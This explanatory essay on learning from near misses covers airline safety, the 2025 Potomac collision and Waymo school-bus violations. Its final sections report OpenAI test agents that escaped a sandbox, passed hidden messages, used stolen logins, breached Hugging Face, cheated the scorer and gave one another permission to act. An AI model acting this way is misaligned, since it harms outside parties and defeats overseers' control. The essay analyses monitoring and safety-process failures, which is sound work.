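Limits on speed and range can keep a failure small enough for people to survive and learn from. Learning takes five steps: reporting the event, reconstructing it, working out its causes, changing the design or the rules, and checking that the change worked. Suppose a customer slips on a wet patch in a shop. If the staff only mop the floor, another customer may slip. If they tell the owner, she may trace the water to a worn freezer seal, replace the seal, and check the next morning whether the floor is dry.

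If a customer slips but isn't hurt, the slip is a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did no serious harm. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, and the people involved survive and can explain what happened.

### The airlines' record

Airlines have the strongest record of learning this way. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated how many passengers boarded commercial flights worldwide for each passenger killed in an accident or attack.

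| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of nearly 40 in about fifty years. In 2024, according to the airline trade association IATA, there were seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or one per 5.8 million, and 244 people on board died. More died in 2025, when a collision near Washington in January and the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June together killed 305 people on board airliners. Fatal accidents are now so rare that the crash of one large aircraft can substantially change a year's death toll, which makes the trend over a decade a better guide.

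One of the airlines' methods began after a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally won't fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. People have reason to trust the system because NASA can't punish them. Voluntary reports can reveal a combination of events that no hazard analyst thought of, but they can't measure how often something happens because nobody knows how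 many incidents go unreported.

Independent investigators also examine airline crashes. Under international rules, crash investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The NTSB doesn't write or enforce US safety rules, so it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend, but it also can't order changes. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists six vehicle safety recommendations, dating back to 2015, for which the NTSB rated the government's response unacceptable.

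### Lessons or better machines

Some of the improvement would have happened without any investigations. Jet engines fail much less often than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines wanted them largely because they made planes faster and needed less maintenance.

But many safety devices exist because of accidents. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when they fly too close to the ground. Wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can push a landing aircraft down, contributed to 26 serious accidents and 620 deaths in the United States between 1964 and 1985. Engineers then developed detectors, and airlines trained pilots to escape it. The last fatal US airliner crash that investigators blamed mainly on wind shear was in 1994. This is better evidence of learning than the overall trend, because one kind of accident almost disappeared after people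 introduced remedies.

Barnett and Reig Torra also found that in 2018–22 the risk per boarding was over 30 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so aircraft design can't explain most of the gap. Maintenance, training, airports and enforcement probably matter a great deal, and investigators often recommend changes to them. Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from learning from accidents and near misses, because aircraft developed alongside those lessons.

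### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided at night about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes it as the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

The jet was preparing to land when the controller asked its pilots to switch to runway 33, whose approach passed over a helicopter route. According to Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*, a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet was less than 75 feet from a landing aircraft. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

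*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, described several smaller problems that night. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were present to divide the work. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" with 10 aircraft, and had 12 about 90 seconds before the collision. Poor radio reception kept the helicopter crew from hearing that the jet was "circling" to the other runway. Later, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key and blocked the instruction to pass behind the jet. The crew twice told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear, but five airliners were approaching in the dark, and the crew may have been watching the wrong one.

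This combination of small failures resembles a normal accident, but the underlying hazard was foreseeable. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. The Air Current describes a nearly identical close call at the same place on 24 May 2013, when a regional jet abandoned its landing and narrowly avoided a helicopter.

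The NTSB counted 15,214 events in which two aircraft came within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which happened on roughly one commercial flight in 62. Most were not near misses in the ordinary sense, and staff at a busy airport could easily come to see them as normal. But in 85 cases, or about two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. By the rule of three, 85 such passes without a collision show only that fewer than about one in 28 ends in a collision, which is a poor reason to treat them as harmless.

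The NTSB found that the FAA had the data but didn't analyse it enough, and didn't act on concerns from local controllers and helicopter operators. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff didn't notice that crews routinely flew above the route's height limit. Controllers often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. Homendy explains that because this had repeatedly worked, controllers found it harder to notice when it was failing.

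The investigation also identified equipment that could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) includes earlier recommendations on this technology. The board issued 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

Six weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged the FAA to keep helicopters off that part of the route whenever airliners were using runway 33. The FAA soon restricted helicopters there, and nearly all the evidence for its decision had existed before the collision.

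### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, because children may be crossing. Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in 2025 they began to drive past such buses.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car in Atlanta drives around a stopped bus near children who are getting off |
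| 17 October 2025 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs new software on its cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant wrongly tells a car in Austin that a bus has no active signals |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

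NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on. The rule and the change each had a sensible purpose, but Waymo's checks before release didn't catch the hazard they created together.

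NHTSA learned from the news that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. The incident wasn't in the crash reports that companies must file, because there had been no crash. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Cities without cameras on their school buses might have had the same problem without knowing it. Koopman, a safety researcher, points out that most reports came from Austin because school buses there carry cameras that record violations.

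On 20 November the Austin school district told Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) describes one in which a car drove on while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software. Those five don't prove that the update failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it on every car until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

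Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that people in Austin had made more than 10,000 illegal school bus passes a year. That is about 280 per school week, compared with 1.5 per week for Waymo that autumn. Waymo's cars therefore did worse than people unless they made up at least half a per cent of the traffic that met school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse.

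### The remote assistant's mistake

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

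The November update corrected the software's reasons for driving on, but here the software had stopped and a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. Waymo could have made the car wait whenever it detected flashing lights, whatever the assistant said. The car would then sometimes get stuck behind a parked bus with faulty lights, but a delay is much less serious than hitting a child. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and its investigation was still open when the account was published in March.

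### Whether the fix worked

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, five more than in its November letter. Those five came in roughly five school weeks. At the autumn rate of 1.5 a week, the district could have expected seven or eight, with a 24 per cent chance of five or fewer. The update might have reduced violations, but a drop this small could also be due to chance.

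NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA is using the query to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so the query is not a finding that the recall failed.

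The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's update is also weaker evidence that the update failed than it sounds. Suppose NHTSA counted nine school weeks before Waymo finished the update and 30 after it. Even if the update had halved the number of violations per week, about 62 per cent would still have come afterwards. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, reports that even the total number of incidents is hidden.

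Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is stronger evidence of progress, because even one violation a week would have added up to about 20 over the school weeks from April to early November. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a penalty, so Waymo's cars may still have committed violations. The lack of citations also doesn't show that the November 2025 update worked, since violations continued into the new year and later changes may be responsible for any improvement.

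The query was still open on 20 November 2026, when Waymo announced two more recalls, one of them for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on a remedy. Stopping the affected activity protects people even if the company has misunderstood the cause. The FAA accepted more risk when it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing changed its software.

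### When the first failure is the disaster

Learning from failure works only if the warnings arrive before the disaster. Suppose a hidden fault causes *k* near misses for every disaster, in random order, and each near miss has a chance *q* of leading the organisation to fix the fault. The chance that the disaster comes before the fix is

1/(1 + *kq*)

| Near misses per disaster (*k*) | Chance that each leads to a fix (*q*) | Chance that the disaster comes first |
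|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | Not applicable | 100% |

An organisation that receives hundreds of warnings per disaster can ignore most of them and still usually fix the fault in time. If it receives only one warning per disaster, its chance of fixing the fault in time is just 50%, even if it responds perfectly. Before a new kind of system enters service, nobody knows how many warnings it will produce.

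Airlines could also learn from the disasters themselves, because an airliner crash leaves the rest of the industry intact to study the wreckage and change thousands of similar aircraft. An accidental nuclear war might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Nuclear forces can still learn from false alarms, but the 1979 false alarm repeated part of the 1962 one.

The speed of an investigation also matters. The NTSB took a year to complete its Washington investigation, which is reasonable for aircraft that stay in service for decades. If a company replaces an AI model every few months, investigators may not explain a failure until after the model has been replaced. Their findings will still help if the failure came from how the company trains or supervises its models, but may be of little use if the cause was specific to one version.

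### Incident reporting for AI

Outside transport, AI has some compulsory incident reporting but little that resembles the airlines' system. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

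The law recognises four kinds of incident, and three of them require harm to have occurred. For example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Only the fourth kind clearly includes near misses. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

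The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these incidents mainly by actual harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. Volunteers run the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports, many of them from the news. It can record a robotaxi failure that someone filmed, but not a failure that only a company's staff saw.

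AI developers appear to have no counterpart to NASA's reporting system for aviation. Such a system would let engineers report near misses to a neutral body without fear of punishment, and let engineers at rival companies learn from the reports. It would be harder to run for AI than for airlines. Unlike a pilot's report about a confusing approach, a report about a model's escape from its controls might reveal how its developer trains models or help an attacker repeat the escape. The neutral body would need enough expertise to remove those details while leaving enough for other developers to act on.

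## Safety measures at AI laboratories and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents were leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet from an environment meant to block access. OpenAI did not stop its tests after this near miss. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers.

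### What the laboratories had in place

The leading AI companies' published safety policies have much in common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development, set times for testing, and oversight from inside and outside the company. The table describes OpenAI's policy in July 2026.

| Measure | How it works | At OpenAI |
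|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A dangerous ability triggers extra safeguards | "High" requires them before release, "Critical" during development too |
| Tests before release | Staff measure dangerous abilities | Included ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks |
| Isolated test environment, or sandbox | Confines the effects of a model's actions | No direct internet access, but a link to a shared server that supplied software |
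| Monitoring | Software looks for dangerous behaviour | Covered most internal coding but only part of the research |
| Incident response | Staff investigate alerts and can stop a test | On-call staff, under rules that OpenAI has since tightened |

Two of these measures conflict. METR lists testing that doesn't underestimate a model's full abilities as another common element, and testers usually do this by removing safeguards that would hold the model back. This makes the test more dangerous, so it needs a stronger sandbox.

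OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement abilities, but not for the two areas closest to what the agents did in July, "Undermining Safeguards" and long-range autonomy. It lists those only as research topics, for which OpenAI was still developing tests.

### Signals and decisions from May to July

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of the dates below.

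| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Tried to get around the internet block when training tasks needed missing files, and began leaving messages on the shared server | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet and used strangers' exposed logins to create pages on Hugging Face | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
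| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during a hacking test | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded the shared server until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, and took the server offline |
| 6 to 7 July | | Staff rebuilt the server, closed the known gaps and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | |
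| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 to 17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 to 21 July | | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

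The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories while looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face's daily figures add up to 17,613 recorded actions, according to Dubach, a blogger.

Staff investigating the 27 June alert worked out that agents were exchanging messages through the shared server. When that server failed eight days later, the leaders handling the failure did not recognise that the messages existed or why they mattered. They treated the incident as a break-in through known gaps, which they closed. Agents found another gap within about a day of the tests restarting.

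The 19 July alert was partly luck. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered it, and that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server in their evidence.

The break-in came 46 days after the agents first successfully used the internet. OpenAI staff noticed the behaviour within days but did not understand how serious it was until 20 July. As at Three Mile Island, the people in charge had enough time to act but misinterpreted what they saw.

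### Which safeguards were off, and why

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous cyberattacks. This was reasonable, because testers learn little about a model's ability to do a task if it refuses to try. The tests also lacked two protections that customers get: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

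Nobody was monitoring the tests, although OpenAI could have done so and still measured the models' full ability, because a monitor that only watches doesn't make a model perform worse. The company already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that an agent writes out as it works, on many training runs and on most internal coding. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those monitors did not run on these tests because the company had concentrated its monitoring on coding rather than research.

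OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had also improved its monitors with hindsight. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert on 27 June had not stopped the test. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With a day's warning, following that rule would have been enough to prevent the breach.

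OpenAI also found that its commercial software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. If 600 agents would otherwise have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six. That few might have been enough to cause harm, since a single agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face logins.

### No release, so no release review

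Most of the damage came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have reached a release review. Some of the other agents ran on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards its customers get, and approval of the commercial version would not have covered that use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only after a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI learns whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities by running tests such as ExploitGym, so the rule can take effect too late to protect anyone from the test itself. The blogger thezvi argued in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the prototype had to be classed as Critical, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts drew the same conclusion from the attack.

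A laboratory could contain every new model as if it had the most dangerous ability its test can detect until the results are in, just as a chemist puts up a blast shield before testing an unknown powder. Some tests would have more protection than they needed, but a review before testing would also cover models that nobody plans to sell.

Incident-reporting laws may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

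### Normal accident or preventable one

OpenAI's explanation supports both readings. The company blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" but accepts that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

The case for a normal accident is that several ordinary features combined in a way that nobody had planned:

- **Tasks without a known solution.** None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the server, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others.
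- **Persistence.** OpenAI had trained the prototype to keep working on hard problems, and agents that worked longer were more likely to find the messages.
- **Cooperation.** OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams through an approved tool. It believes they carried this habit over to the shared server.
- **Faulty lessons.** Some training tasks accidentally rewarded agents for breaking out of bounds. The prototype also trained while the server was giving agents a message board and internet access, so a fault in training probably shaped its behaviour in later tests.

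Some agents also misunderstood the scoring. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research was one of three outside investigators. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating. Some had read online that the scorer checked how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version didn't, so many agents could not have raised their scores by attacking Hugging Face.

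Agents also took each other's word for what was allowed. One wrote that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The US fighter pilots over Iraq in 1994 had relied on each other in a similar way. Some agents refused to take part, but this didn't stop the rest.

The case for a preventable accident is that OpenAI had evidence of most of these problems before 11 July.

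| Contributing cause | What OpenAI could have known beforehand |
|---|---|
| Agents exchanged messages | Staff saw this in late May and again on 27 June |
| Agents reached the internet | Staff saw this in late May |
| Some tasks might be impossible | The dataset's creators had warned of this, and 198 had no recorded solution |
| Nobody was monitoring the tests | OpenAI chose where to run its monitors |
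| Training rewarded breaking out of bounds | OpenAI knew the general problem, but measured its growth in this model only afterwards |
| The shared server had further flaws | These were unknown, but agents had already exploited others in the same software |

Critics argue that the breach was preventable. thezvi calls it the result of "a total lack of oversight" and says that the model made little effort to hide from OpenAI, which wasn't looking. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The missed signals are good evidence of poor oversight, but they don't by themselves establish that OpenAI put growth before safety.

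METR's staff, who investigated with Greenblatt, put more weight on how the models came to behave as they did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR is asking for outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

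*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the decisions made in May and June, so nearly everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are believable because they are embarrassing, but no independent investigator has checked whether they are complete.

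The breach seems more likely to have been preventable than not. Staff had seen the central hazard, agents reaching the internet and working together, more than six weeks before the attack, although nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events. Stopping the tests on 27 June, or keeping them off after 5 July until someone had explained the messages, would probably have prevented this breach. Leaving the tests unmonitored also does not meet Perrow's condition that everyone was trying very hard to be safe. The 27 June decision may be an early sign of the normalisation of deviance, because staff recognised the behaviour and let it continue, but one decision can't show that standards were slipping over time.

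Normal accident theory still explains why closing one gap did not end the danger. Agents that keep searching for a way out will eventually try combinations of faults that no reviewer has considered.

### Incidents at other laboratories

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic's cases look the most similar to OpenAI's. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of Anthropic's models, one of them internal, broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

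An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that "every major AI lab" had identified the problem. KPBS names no incident at Google, so its examples don't fully support that claim. KPBS also reports California's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Comparing that number with the few incidents other companies have disclosed would be unfair, because companies may differ in how carefully they search their records and what they count.

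Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat on 12.6 per cent of them and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7.8 per cent, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Every laboratory's models attempted to cheat to some degree, so the tendency seems to come from training methods that the companies share. A laboratory without a known breach therefore has little reason to feel safe.

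### The model that OpenAI held back

In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

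This is the clearest public case of safety tests stopping a release at OpenAI. The company gave up a launch that was weeks away after the tests found a fault similar to the one behind the July breach. The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI's reviews work under ordinary commercial pressure, because the company was under intense scrutiny at the time. A review also can't catch a fault that disappears whenever the model recognises that it is being tested.

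Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the customers who would have used it, but would not have protected Hugging Face, which never used the prototype that attacked it. According to a headline summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by 18 November and rated it Critical for cybersecurity. Such ratings measure what a model can do, so they can't show whether the new model stays within its limits more reliably.

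### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI shut down the prototype in July and later paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that the largest run restarted on 28 August.

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model had contacted an outside chatbot, and that training then resumed without internet access. The sandbox had failed again, but this time monitoring was in place, whereas in July the agents had used the internet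 for 11 days before the alert that exposed them.

OpenAI also reviewed older records and found cases that a monitor limited to new tests would have missed. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September the company had told dozens of organisations about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models, and that US government departments were among those affected.

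In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identity number, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. If someone cancels the number, the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests so that the models don't run unsupervised. Each research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case.

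Control Room alone would have made little difference in July, because the delay came from recognising the danger and deciding to stop. Its 35-second shutdown begins only when a person or monitoring system gives the order. The new monitors and the 30-minute rule address the earlier steps. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm. Staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real alarms.

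OpenAI also uses teams of its own models to attack its sandboxes to find gaps. This is a sensible way to search faster than people can, but the models may all miss the same gaps, and the results stay inside the company.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a court to impose financial penalties and order changes to the company's practices. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the case goes ahead, the court could require OpenAI to hand over records from May and June that the outside investigators did not examine.
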